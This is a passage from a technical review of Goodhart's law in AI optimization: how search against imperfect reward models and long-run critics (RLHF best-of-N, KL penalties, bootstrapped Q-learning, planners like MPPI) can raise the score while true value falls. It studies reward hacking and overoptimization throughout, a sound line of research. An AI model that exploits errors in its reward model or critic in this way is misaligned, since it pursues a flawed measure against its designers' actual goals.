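Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call the noisy scorer's problem *regressional Goodhart*: selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the noise in it. They regard this as unavoidable for any inexact measure. The glitchy scorer is a case of *extremal Goodhart*, in which selection pushes into a region where the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds. (They also describe causal Goodhart, in which acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal, and adversarial Goodhart, in which somebody else games the measure.)

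Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways the extremal kind can arise. One is *model insufficiency*, where a learned approximation is good over the range of the data and bad outside it. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length: if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may score longer answers higher without limit. The other is a *change in regime*, where the relation between the measure and the goal is itself different outside that range, as when the wind blows harder than an instrument was built to measure. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model of a regime change, the goal equals the measure plus one constant below a threshold and plus another constant above it. The glitchy scorer fits this model exactly, with constants of 0 and −10.

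*Regressional Goodhart* may be a misleading name. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online response to Garrabrant's original list, objects that nothing collapses in this case, since the statistical relation between measure and goal still holds among the high scores. That seems right for the present question, because a purely regressional error doesn't make harder search harmful. Gao and colleagues prove a version of this for normally distributed true rewards with independent errors that are either normal or small and bounded. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, a gain in true reward of

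$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

This fraction holds exactly for normal errors and approximately for small bounded ones. It is always positive, so they attribute the declines they measured mainly to extremal Goodhart.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, explains that Bayesian reasoning largely deals with regressional errors, but extremal errors are harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply as optimization increases. Byrnes's objection to LeCun's critic is about extremal errors, so showing only that the critic is accurate on average doesn't answer it.

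### What the tails of the error decide

Even an error that is independent of a plan's quality can do more damage than the noisy scorer's error, depending on how quickly large errors become rare. To score $u$, a good plan worth 2 needs an error of $u-2$, and a mediocre plan worth 0 needs an error of $u$. If errors are standard normal, the good plan's error is about 400 times as likely as the mediocre plan's at $u = 4$, and tens of millions of times as likely at $u = 10$. If the probability density of errors falls exponentially, as $e^{-x}$, the ratio is about 7.4 at every score. If it falls as a power law, say $x^{-4}$, the ratio is 16 at $u = 4$, 2.4 at $u = 10$ and 1.08 at $u = 100$, so very high scores give almost no information about which plan is better.

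In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work out these cases, assuming that error and true value are independent. They study the correlation between score and true value among the top-scoring options. With normal errors, the correlation shrinks towards zero extremely slowly, and further selection keeps raising the true value. With exponential errors and a bounded true value, the true value rises to a plateau. They call this weak Goodhart, because further optimization is useless but harmless. With power-law errors whose tail is thicker than that of the true value, the correlation becomes negative, so further selection lowers the true value. They call this strong Goodhart.

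They also suggest a rough limit on selection when errors have thick tails. If the score and true value have correlation $\rho$, selecting a smaller fraction than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$ may be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.99 would justify keeping the top 14%, which is like choosing the best of about seven plans. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. This limit is far too strict for a scorer with normal errors, so using it well requires knowing how thick the tails are.

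Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reach similar conclusions about RLHF. They call an error *heavy-tailed* if its probability of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$. Suppose a planner accepts only plans that score above a threshold, and the error is independent of true value. If the error is heavy-tailed, meets a mild regularity condition, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, then as the threshold rises the average true value of the accepted plans returns to the average over all plans, because plans pass the threshold almost entirely through large errors. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted plans grows without bound as the threshold rises.

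Even heavy-tailed errors can only reduce the planner's average result to that of choosing at random, as long as the errors are independent of plan quality. For any given error, a better plan gets a higher score, so it has at least as good a chance of being selected. Selecting by score does worse than random on average only if the scorer overrates bad plans in particular.

The glitchy scorer gives its 10-point bonus to the worst plans, and the true return at N = 256 is −2.56. If the bonus went to a random 1% of plans instead, the true return would be about 1.5 at N = 16, drop to 0.8 at N = 256, and return to about 1.5 at N = 1,000, when enough plans would have the bonus for the search to find a good one among them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* reports best-of-N runs in which true reward fell from the first extra samples. If those declines were real and not sampling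 noise, error independent of true reward can't have caused them.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

The KL penalty in RLHF is meant to keep the optimized policy close to a trusted one, and restricting a planner to familiar plans has the same purpose. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under the trusted policy are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the trusted policy. The true value of such a policy may be no better than that of the trusted one.

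Their construction raises the probability of scoring above some large $t$ to $c/t$ and leaves everything else in proportion. The average score rises by at least about $c$. The divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{P(\text{score} > t)}$$

For a heavy-tailed score, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so this expression goes to zero as $t$ increases. For example, suppose a score exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, and $c = 5$. At $t = 1{,}000$, the new policy gains about 7.5 points of average score at a divergence of about 0.07. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it gains the same amount at a divergence of about 0.00014. If the tail were exponential, the divergence would stay close to 5 in both cases, and the penalty would work as intended.

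The policy behaves normally almost all the time and very rarely does something with an enormous score. KL divergence averages over behavior, so a tiny probability of a wild plan adds very little to it. A hard limit on each plan separately would not average over plans this way.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but not whether training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, the score and the divergence would more likely grow together, which might allow true value to grow too. They suspect that a fixed cap on the divergence would go badly, but they support this only with an informal model. Their extension from score distributions to policies assumes that actions have deterministic results and that the return depends only on the final state. These assumptions fit a language model's finished answer better than a robot that accumulates costs along the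 way.

A scorer with bounded output can't produce this particular failure, but a bound doesn't make search safe in general. Capping the glitchy scorer's output at 3 would still let the bad plan beat all but about one in 740 ordinary plans. Capping can also misstate the objective when extreme outcomes are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would no longer have any reason to take huge losses into account.

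### Light tails and dependent errors

Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of the score distributions of two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, for the larger model, 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked close to normal. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but they give more weight to the chat model's text, which is the more realistic starting point. They then ran an automated search for token sequences with very high scores. A policy that produced the best sequence from this search 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

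So these reward models seem to be light-tailed. That suggests light-tailed errors without proving it, and a stronger search might have turned up larger scores. It also leaves a puzzle, because light-tailed *independent* errors shouldn't lead to overoptimization, and Gao and colleagues plainly observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that errors depend on quality: the features that earn an undeserved score may also make an answer worse. (They allow that the reward models Gao and colleagues used might simply have had heavier tails.)

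Selecting by a score can fail even when the score's errors have light tails and average zero at every true value, if the distribution of the errors depends on the true value. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true values are standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 for plans with a true value between −1 and 1, and zero for all other plans. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted plans goes to zero, because a very high score is more likely to come from a mediocre plan with a large error than from a plan that deserves it. In an example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but its tail is thickest for the worst options. The average true value of the selected options then falls without limit as the threshold rises.

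Kwa and colleagues made their measurements on reward models. The corresponding test for a critic would examine its errors on the plans a planner proposes. It would have to check both how large those errors get and how they vary with the true return.

### A critic whose error has a known limit

Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, prove a result specifically about long-run critics. Their agent starts from a trained policy $\pi_0$ and multiplies the probability of each action $a$ by $e^{\eta Q(a)}$, where $Q(a)$ is the critic's prediction of long-run return. The number $\eta$ is the inverse of the temperature. Suppose the learned critic is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ on any action. Let $\pi$ be the policy that the true critic would produce and $\tilde\pi$ the one that the learned critic produces. Then

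$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tilde\pi) \le 2\eta\varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{TV}(\pi, \tilde\pi) \le \tfrac12\left(e^{2\eta\varepsilon} - 1\right)$$

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions.

The exponential amplification of critic errors that Dong and colleagues describe is an upper bound, and often a loose one. TV can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once $\eta\varepsilon$ passes about 0.55. Suppose two actions are equally likely at the start and worth 1.0 and 1.1, and the critic swaps their values, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$. At $\eta = 5$, the bound is 0.86 and the actual TV distance is 0.24. At $\eta = 50$, the bound is about 11,000 and the actual distance is 0.99.

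At that point the two policies do nearly opposite things, and the agent has lost about 0.1 of return. In general, if a critic's error never exceeds $\varepsilon$, choosing by its scores lowers the average true return of a single choice by at most $2\varepsilon$ compared with not searching. This is because reweighting by the score never lowers the average score, and the average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the average true return both before and after reweighting. The bound holds for any $\eta$ and for best-of-N. It needs no assumption about the tails of the error distribution, because the errors are bounded.

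So a critic with a small maximum error is safe to search against, at least when making one choice at a time. But training a critic only makes its errors small on average over the training data, and doesn't limit the maximum error. The glitchy scorer, for example, has an average squared error of 1 but a maximum error of 10. Dong and colleagues also report robot-arm tasks in which the success rate fell from over 80% to almost nothing. The training loss exploded in those runs, though, so unstable training explains the drop at least as well as the lemma does.

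### What a planner can guarantee

If the maximum error can't be determined, it may still be possible to estimate how much the errors vary. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) examines how useful that estimate would be to a planner. The paper considers a short-term reward model summed over the steps of a plan, but the argument applies to any scorer.

Start with N proposals. Before any search, each has weight $1/N$. The planner then gives proposal $i$ a new weight $p_i$, which multiplies its old one by $w_i = N p_i$. Let $\Delta$ be the resulting gain in average true return and $\hat\Delta$ the gain in average score. The distance the search has moved is

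$$s = \sqrt{\tfrac1N \sum_i (w_i - 1)^2}$$

This is zero without any search, and $\sqrt{N-1}$ if the planner puts everything on one plan, or about 16 for the best of 256. If $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the proposals, their Lemma 1 states that

$$|\hat\Delta - \Delta| \le \sigma_e\, s$$

The bound follows from applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the gap $\hat\Delta - \Delta$, which equals the average of $(w_i - 1)(e_i - \bar e)$, where $e_i$ is the error on plan $i$ and $\bar e$ is the mean error. An error that is the same for every plan cancels, since it doesn't affect the choice. The bound is exact in the worst case, when the score overrates each plan in proportion to the extra weight the plan receives.

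If all that is known about the error is that its standard deviation is at most $\sigma$, the largest true gain a planner can guarantee is therefore $\hat\Delta - \sigma s$. The same inequality limits the gain in score to $\hat\sigma s$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. These two bounds give Theorem 1. If $\sigma \ge \hat\sigma$, no search can guarantee a gain, and the best guarantee comes from not searching. If $\sigma < \hat\sigma$, some search can guarantee a gain. The best guarantee then comes from weights that are zero below a cutoff score and rise linearly above it, and searching beyond a certain point makes the guarantee worse.

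The threshold is less strict than it sounds. Independent errors essentially never cross it, because the spread of the scores then includes the spread of the true returns as well as that of the errors. To cross it, the scorer must greatly overrate the bad proposals relative to the good ones. Human comparisons determine a reward model's scores only up to scale. When Bakshi and Bose choose the scale that best fits the true returns, a gain is guaranteed if score and true return correlate positively across the proposals. A critic trained on real intrinsic costs should already be in the right units.

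The guarantee is very weak for hard search, where the planner always takes the top-scoring plan. With N candidates, the allowance for error is $\sigma\sqrt{N-1}$, while the top score grows only like $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ if scores are normally distributed, so adding candidates worsens the guarantee without limit. For the noisy scorer at N = 256, the top score is 4 and the allowance is 16, so the guarantee is only that the loss will not exceed 12, while the actual result is a gain of 2.

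The guarantee is stronger if the errors are *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. A standard inequality then replaces the allowance with $\sigma\sqrt2\, d$, where $d$ is the KL distance from the distribution that the plans come from. For the best of 256, this allowance is about 3, and the noisy scorer has a guaranteed gain of about 1. Without the sub-Gaussian assumption, someone who knows only the errors' standard deviation can't rule out the glitchy scorer, so the guarantee has to cover it.

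Bakshi and Bose also estimate how many human comparisons are needed to guarantee any gain when the scorer is linear in known features of a plan. The number grows in proportion to how much more widely the proposals vary than the plans in the training data, so a planner that proposes more varied plans needs more comparisons even if it does the same amount of search.

### Where search starts to hurt

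Proposition 2 in *Goodhart in the Planner* gives the exact point at which more pressure turns harmful, for planners that weight each plan by $e^{\eta \hat G}$. Write $p_\eta$ for the distribution over plans at pressure $\eta$. Then

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\, E_{p_\eta}[G] = \mathrm{Cov}_{p_\eta}(G, \hat G)$$

A little more pressure moves weight towards plans with higher scores. The average true return rises if score and true return are positively correlated among the plans the planner currently favors, and falls once that correlation turns negative. This requires no assumption about tails or independence. A good correlation across all the proposals does not prevent this decline, because the plans the planner favors change as pressure increases. For best-of-N, the same formula holds as N grows, except that the logarithm of a plan's percentile replaces its score.

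At the start of the search, the true return rises with KL distance at a rate of $\sqrt2\,\rho\,\sigma_G$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and true return across the proposals and $\sigma_G$ is the standard deviation of true returns. This initial rate is 1.00 for the noisy scorer and 0.91 for the glitchy scorer, so the first gains hardly distinguish them. With exponential weights, the glitchy scorer's correlation turns negative once the bad plans' share of the weight rises from 1% to about 4.6%, and the true return peaks at 0.08, compared with 1.11 for best-of-N. Exponential weights depend on the size of an error, whereas best-of-N uses only the ranking, so a top score of 7 has the same effect as a top score of 5. For scorers that make rare but huge mistakes, the search method may matter as much as the search strength.

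*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes from the theorems on error tails that nobody can tell in advance where optimization becomes harmful, and that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. The table of the two scorers supports the first conclusion, at least for someone who has only the average error and the results of small searches. The second depends on how real errors relate to real quality, which the theorems don't establish.

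## Errors peculiar to critics that predict the long run

A critic has all the problems that a reward model has with single choices, and predicting the long run changes how its errors behave. Many critics learn partly from their own predictions, which can turn small errors into large ones. But a planner can reduce the influence of the critic's errors by simulating part of the future before it uses the critic. The theory below is about long-run critics, often combined with a world model. Some of the oldest results are about functions that evaluate positions in two-player games, which work like critics because they estimate who will eventually win.

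### How a maximum gets into the training targets

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, trains a critic $Q(s,a)$ to predict the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best actions afterwards. When the agent receives a reward $r$ and reaches a new state $s'$, the critic's training target is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. (A critic that predicts costs would take a minimum instead.)

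Suppose the critic's estimate for each action is right on average but noisy, with an error $\varepsilon_{a'}$. Writing $Q^*$ for the true values,

$$E\Big[\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') + \varepsilon_{a'}\big)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) credits this result to Thrun and Schwartz (1993). It is the optimizer's curse, with the same proof, but it operates during training. A planner that makes a single choice doesn't reuse the chosen option's inflated score, but Q-learning uses that score as a target for the previous state, and later updates pass the inflation on to the state before that.

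Let $b$ be the average amount by which taking the maximum inflates the estimate, and assume for simplicity that it is the same at every state. If the critic's values are already too high by $B$, the next targets will be too high by $\gamma(b + B)$. Training settles where these two errors are equal:

$$B = \gamma(b+B) \quad\Rightarrow\quad B = \frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma}$$

With $b = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the critic ends up 9.9 too high. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so an error of a tenth of the maximum reward for one step has grown to about a tenth of the maximum return. If each round of updates carries the error back by one step, the error reaches half its final size after 69 rounds.

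If the critic were 9.9 too high everywhere, the agent would still choose the same actions, but a bias that varies between states can change its choices. For example, if one region of states has a true return of 50 and a bias of 0.05 per step, and another has a true return of 47 and a bias of 0.1 per step, the critic will predict 54.95 for the better region and 56.9 for the worse one. The bias is largest where the estimates are noisy and many actions are about equally good. Estimates tend to be noisy where the critic has little data, so bootstrapping can make those states look attractive.

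Bootstrapping also makes isolated errors easier for a planner to find. If a reward model badly overrates one answer in a million, the error may never matter, because a search would have to find that answer by chance. If a bootstrapped critic with a discount factor of 0.99 overrates one state by 10, repeated updates can raise its estimate for a state 50 steps earlier by up to $0.99^{50} \times 10 \approx 6$. The estimates rise along the path to the overrated state, so a planner that looks only a few steps ahead can follow them there.

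Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this bias also arises when an actor is trained by gradient through a critic. This matters for LeCun's agent, which would mostly adjust its actions by gradients rather than compare a list of them. The proof compares two equally small steps, one along the learned critic's gradient and one along the gradient of the true values. The learned critic's estimate is at least as high for the first step as for the second, but the second has the higher true value. If the critic doesn't underestimate the second step on average, it must therefore overestimate the first, which is the one the actor takes. The actor then takes overrated actions more often, and the critic's next targets depend on these new choices. Van Hasselt's Double Q-learning (2010) tries to break this link by using a second critic to score the action that the first rates highest.

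### Learning from costs that really occurred

Errors don't build up this way under LeCun's simplest training rule, because it trains the critic on recorded intrinsic costs, which involve neither a maximum nor the critic's own predictions. Random variation in these costs averages out as data accumulate, but a planner can still exploit the errors that remain.

There are also methods in between. A critic can use $n$ steps of observed reward and its own prediction after that. The same argument as before then gives a bias of

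$$B = \frac{\gamma^n b}{1-\gamma^n}$$

With $b = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 9.9 for one step, 0.95 for ten and 0.06 for a hundred. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that such methods reduce bias but increase variance, because the sum of many observed rewards depends on chance events and on every action the agent took.

The critic's dependence on past behaviour is the more serious drawback for a planner. Data from a clumsy policy make the critic overestimate the future cost of states that the planner could handle well. Data from a careful human driver may make it underestimate the danger of a mountain road for an agent that drives badly, and the planner would then tend to favour that road.

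Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, tested an agent called LOOP, which plans a few steps ahead with a learned world model and adds a critic's value at the end. LOOP's usual critic estimates the best achievable return. When they replaced it with one that evaluated the behaviour stored in the agent's memory, LOOP performed poorly on simulated robots, which they attribute mainly to the mismatch between that old behaviour and the planner's. This is some evidence that evaluating old behaviour hurts performance in practice. But the experiment doesn't test the benefit of learning from observed returns, because the substitute critic still bootstrapped, though without a maximum.

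Sikchi and colleagues also compare LOOP with MBOP, an earlier planner whose critic, unlike LOOP's, learned from observed returns. On twelve fixed datasets of robot locomotion, a version of LOOP scored higher on eight and MBOP on four. The planners also differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence about their critics.

### What the planner gains by simulating further

A planner that simulates $H$ steps before consulting the critic chooses actions to maximize

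$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{H-1} + \gamma^H \hat V(s_H)$$

where $r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$ and $\hat V$ is the critic's estimate of the return from the final state. The critic's errors enter with weight $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 0.97 for three steps and 0.37 for a hundred. LeCun's own formula doesn't give this benefit, because it adds the critic's output at every predicted state without discounting. A longer horizon then means more critic terms in the sum.

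Sikchi and colleagues prove a bound on how much return an $H$-step planner can lose compared with the best possible policy. If $J^*$ is the best achievable return and $J_H$ the planner's,

$$J^* - J_H \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[C(\varepsilon_m,H,\gamma) + \frac{\varepsilon_p}{2} + \gamma^H\varepsilon_v\right]$$

$$C(\varepsilon_m,H,\gamma) = R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\, t\,\varepsilon_m \;+\; \gamma^H H\,\varepsilon_m V_{\max}$$

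The critic's error $\varepsilon_v$ is the largest gap, over all states, between $\hat V$ and the best achievable return. It counts twice because the critic may underestimate the best plan and overestimate the one the planner chooses. The planner's shortfall $\varepsilon_p$ is the difference in predicted return between the best plan it could have found and the one it found.

The world model's error $\varepsilon_m$ is the largest total variation distance between its predicted distribution over next states and the true distribution. This error accumulates along a plan, so after $t$ steps the predicted distribution over states may be off by $t\varepsilon_m$, which can distort the reward at that step by up to $t\varepsilon_m$ times the maximum reward $R_{\max}$. The critic may also evaluate the wrong state at the end of the plan, and $V_{\max}$ limits the resulting error. The factor $1/(1-\gamma^H)$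 sums the losses over successive plans, since the proof assumes that the agent carries out all $H$ steps before planning again.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, adapt the theorem to a critic that learns to evaluate the agent's current trained policy, round after round. Their version limits the planner's loss after many rounds. It has the same form as the original, except that the critic's term $\gamma^H\varepsilon_v$ becomes

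$$\gamma^H\,\frac{1+\gamma^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_k$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is the critic's largest error about the trained policy of round $k$. The extra factor, about 20,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$, allows for errors in evaluating one policy to spoil the next.

Within a single plan, the exchange of critic error for model error is easy to see. The following weights are for $\gamma = 0.99$ and the largest possible $V_{\max}$, which is $100R_{\max}$:

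| Steps simulated (H) | Weight on critic error, $\gamma^H$ | Weight on model error, $C/(R_{\max}\varepsilon_m)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 99 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 294 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 947 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 6,276 |

Sikchi and colleagues conclude that lookahead helps when the critic's errors are the larger problem, as they often are when data are scarce. But their bound doesn't identify a best horizon. With this $V_{\max}$, the sum in $C$ simplifies to $\gamma(1-\gamma^H)R_{\max}\varepsilon_m/(1-\gamma)^2$. Dividing by $1-\gamma^H$ makes the model term the same for every $H$, because an agent with longer plans makes fewer of them.

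LeCun's agent would replan after an action or two. With a perfect model and perfect search, looking $H$ steps ahead and then replanning is the same as choosing greedily from values whose largest error is $\gamma^{H-1}\varepsilon_v$. A standard bound for greedy policies then gives a maximum loss of $2\gamma^H\varepsilon_v/(1-\gamma)$. Looking three steps ahead instead of one lowers this bound by only 2%. The original bound falls by two thirds over the same range, almost entirely because the agent uses the critic less often.

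Worst-case bounds of this kind are very loose. In the example above, a world model with $\varepsilon_m = 0.01$ contributes 198 to the bound, although no agent can lose more than 100. Lin and colleagues call their own related bound quite loose because it uses the largest error over all states.

The bound doesn't rule out overoptimization either. Searching harder at a fixed horizon lowers $\varepsilon_p$, which tightens the bound, but the real loss may still rise as long as it stays below the bound.

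Short planning horizons usually worked best in Sikchi and colleagues' experiments. For each of 24 combinations of dataset and training algorithm, they tried planning 2, 4 and 10 steps ahead. Planning 2 steps ahead worked best for 14 combinations, 4 steps for nine, and 10 steps for one. They tuned other settings at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, but it doesn't support the idea that a longer simulation is enough to avoid the critic's errors.

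Lookahead can also leave those errors uncorrected. Lin and colleagues give a toy example with two possible end states, one of which the critic overrates. From one starting point, a short simulation reveals the better route, so the agent never visits the overrated state and never corrects its value. From another starting point, the same error misleads it. A greedy agent would have visited the overrated state straight away and corrected its value.

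### False peaks in the learned value

How a critic's error varies across states matters as well as its size. *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration* (Bagatella and Martius, 2023) studies agents that receive a reward only on reaching a goal, so the true value of a state depends on how soon the agent can reach the goal from it. Whenever the agent is not at the goal but can reach it, some action leads to a state with a higher true value. A learned value function may instead have a *false local optimum*, a state other than the goal that has a higher estimated value than any state the agent can reach in one step. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring state with the highest estimated value will get stuck there.

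The depth of a false peak is the number of steps within which no state has a higher learned value. Suppose a robot is in a corner that the critic rates at 0.60. Every state within two steps scores 0.55 or less, but a doorway three steps away scores 0.65. The peak has depth 2. A planner that looks two steps ahead will stay in the corner if it can, while one that looks three steps ahead will leave for the doorway. Planning further than the depth of the deepest false peak always leads to a state with a higher learned value. The proof of this assumes a perfect model, perfect optimization and predictable transitions, and the agent must carry out each plan in full before replanning.

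More search can therefore repair the effects of a critic's error, but the agent is only guaranteed to reach a state with a higher *learned* value. If the critic also gave 0.99 to a worthless dead end ten steps from the corner, planning ten steps ahead would take the robot there. Deeper search helps when the critic's errors hide a good route behind a small dip in predicted value, but it makes things worse when the critic gives its highest value to a bad state. Byrnes's objection is about the second kind of error.

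Bagatella and Martius tested the idea in four simulated environments, with 200,000 steps of exploratory data in each. Planning with the critic usually beat the actor network trained alongside it, most clearly in a robot pushing task where the learned policies all did badly. In a large maze and a task that required pressing buttons in the right order, planning alone often failed because some errors extended beyond the planning horizon. Success rates in these two tasks rose significantly when the researchers replaced long-range value estimates with chains of short-range ones through states in the data. The experiments mainly compare planners with actor networks, so they don't isolate the effect of search depth. Bagatella and Martius also acknowledge that planning may exploit errors in the world model.

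### When deeper search makes decisions worse

In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl found artificial games in which minimax search, which assumes that each player picks the move that is best for them, chose worse moves when it looked further ahead. This effect is known as *lookahead pathology*. For example, suppose each position has two moves, and each position at the search horizon has an independent 61.8% chance of being a win for the player to move (the proportion that stays the same from level to level). A position is a loss only if both moves lead to wins for the opponent, so misjudging either one can make the result wrong. If the evaluation function has a small error rate that doesn't improve with depth, each further level of search multiplies that rate by about 1.24, and ten levels multiply it by about eight.

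Lookahead pathology, in which searching further ahead leads to worse decisions, is mostly absent from real games because neighbouring positions resemble each other. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reviews the later explanations. Nau and colleagues concluded in 2010 that the pathology is worst when there are many moves per position, nearby positions have unrelated values, and the evaluation function has only a few possible values. They found it in some parts of chess and some versions of the board game Kalah, but it was not widespread. Other researchers have found it in single-agent problems, including path-finding.

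Nguyen and Ramanujan then tested Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods behind the Go program AlphaGo. These methods search moves that look promising more heavily and average the results. They generated games in which each alternative to the correct move loses with a fixed probability, called the critical rate. For each setting, they created 500 games and ran between 10 and 100,000 search iterations. At a critical rate of 1, more search eventually made decisions worse, whatever the evaluation function, the number of moves per position or the amount of exploration. At 0.9, the effect was clearest with many moves per position and a lot of exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

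They also prove that more search can reduce performance even with a *perfect* evaluation function, given a critical rate of 1 and enough exploration. The search then spreads evenly over the tree and averages the values it finds. With two moves per position, the difference between the share of winning positions beneath the right move and the share beneath the wrong one halves at every level. Ten levels down, the difference is about one in a thousand, so the averages are nearly the same. A fall in performance with more search therefore doesn't prove that the evaluation function is at fault.

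These results don't carry over directly to LeCun's planner, which has no opponent and minimizes a cost instead of averaging. Many physical states also have neighbours with similar costs, which should make pathology less likely. Exceptions include the edge of a cliff, where one wrong action greatly raises the cost. Nguyen and Ramanujan's estimates for chess suggest that such situations can be common. In 40–50% of the positions they sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move would change the outcome. They leave open whether Monte Carlo tree search is pathological in real applications.

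Even without an opponent, a planner that looks further ahead usually chooses among more final states. With two actions per step, there are as many as eight final states after three steps and 1,024 after ten. If those states are equally good and the critic's errors are independent and standard normal, the largest error averages 1.42 among eight states and about 3.25 among 1,024. After discounting at $\gamma = 0.99$, the critic still inflates the chosen state's score by an average of 1.38 at three steps and 2.94 at ten. Discounting shrinks each error more at the longer horizon, but the planner chooses among more of them. An experiment that increases depth and the number of candidates together can't separate these two effects.

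### More or less exploitable than a reward model

Bootstrapping is the clearest reason to expect a critic to be more exploitable than a reward model. Unlike a reward model, a bootstrapped critic is trained on targets computed partly from its own predictions, so its optimistic errors can accumulate and spread to preceding states.

A planner can compute the intrinsic cost of each state it simulates, which leaves less for the critic to estimate, whereas a reward model that scores a finished answer determines the whole score. At the horizons researchers commonly use, though, simulation only slightly reduces the effect of the critic's error. Lin and colleagues plan three steps ahead with $\gamma = 0.99$, which lowers the weight of that error by only 3%. To reduce an accumulated bias of 9.9 to 0.1 by discounting alone, the planner would have to simulate about 460 steps with a world model that stayed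 accurate throughout.

A critic trained only on observed costs avoids the errors that accumulate through bootstrapping, and it still benefits from whatever the planner can simulate accurately. It should therefore be harder to exploit than a reward model with errors of similar size and shape. The main extra risk is that its data come from behaviour safer than the planner's own. LeCun's published training rule is closest to this kind of critic, but the discounted sums he suggests as a richer target are usually learned by bootstrapping.

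## Experiments that vary sampling search against a fixed scorer

The most direct test for overoptimization is to freeze a scorer, change only how hard the planner searches, and measure the true return at each setting. Bakshi and Bose ran this test on simulated robots, in the same preprint as their theorems on what a planner can guarantee. Their scorer is a reward model rather than a long-run critic. It scores single steps, and the planner adds up the scores over a short horizon. A few other studies have varied the search against a learned critic, but their measurements are less thorough and their results conflict.

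### A robot planner that searches harder

Bakshi and Bose used model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a common planning method in robotics. At every time step, the planner goes through the same cycle:

1. A cloned policy, which is a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour, lays out a plan for the next 20 steps.
2. The planner adds random noise to this plan 256 times, which gives it 256 proposals.
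3. It runs each proposal in a simulator and adds up the reward model's scores for the 20 steps. The sum is the proposal's predicted return, $\hat G_i$.
4. It gives each proposal a weight proportional to $e^{\hat G_i/\lambda}$.
5. The robot carries out the first action of the weighted average of all the proposals, and the cycle starts again.

The temperature $\lambda$ sets the strength of the search. If one proposal's predicted return is 0.05 higher than another's, it gets 1.02 times the weight at $\lambda = 3$, which Bakshi and Bose call gentle search, and about 150 times the weight at $\lambda = 0.01$, which they call hard search. The planner predicted states with the true simulator, so errors in those predictions couldn't cause failures. Bakshi and Bose also ran the planner with the true reward in place of the learned one. Any harm from hard search in that setting can't be due to errors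 in the reward model.

Two of the tasks involve walking robots, a cheetah and a hopper, with 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons each. In the others, a robot arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. For the arm, a simulated judge labelled up to 2,000 pairs of clips and agreed with the true ranking 86–88% of the time. The two researchers also labelled some pairs themselves. The table gives the average true return for five settings, with 500 synthetic labels for the arm unless marked otherwise. "No search" means all proposals have equal weight.

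| Task | Cloned policy alone | No search | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 412 | 233 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper | 502 | 418 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer | 898 | 852 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 852 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate-slide | 1,111 | 1,051 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

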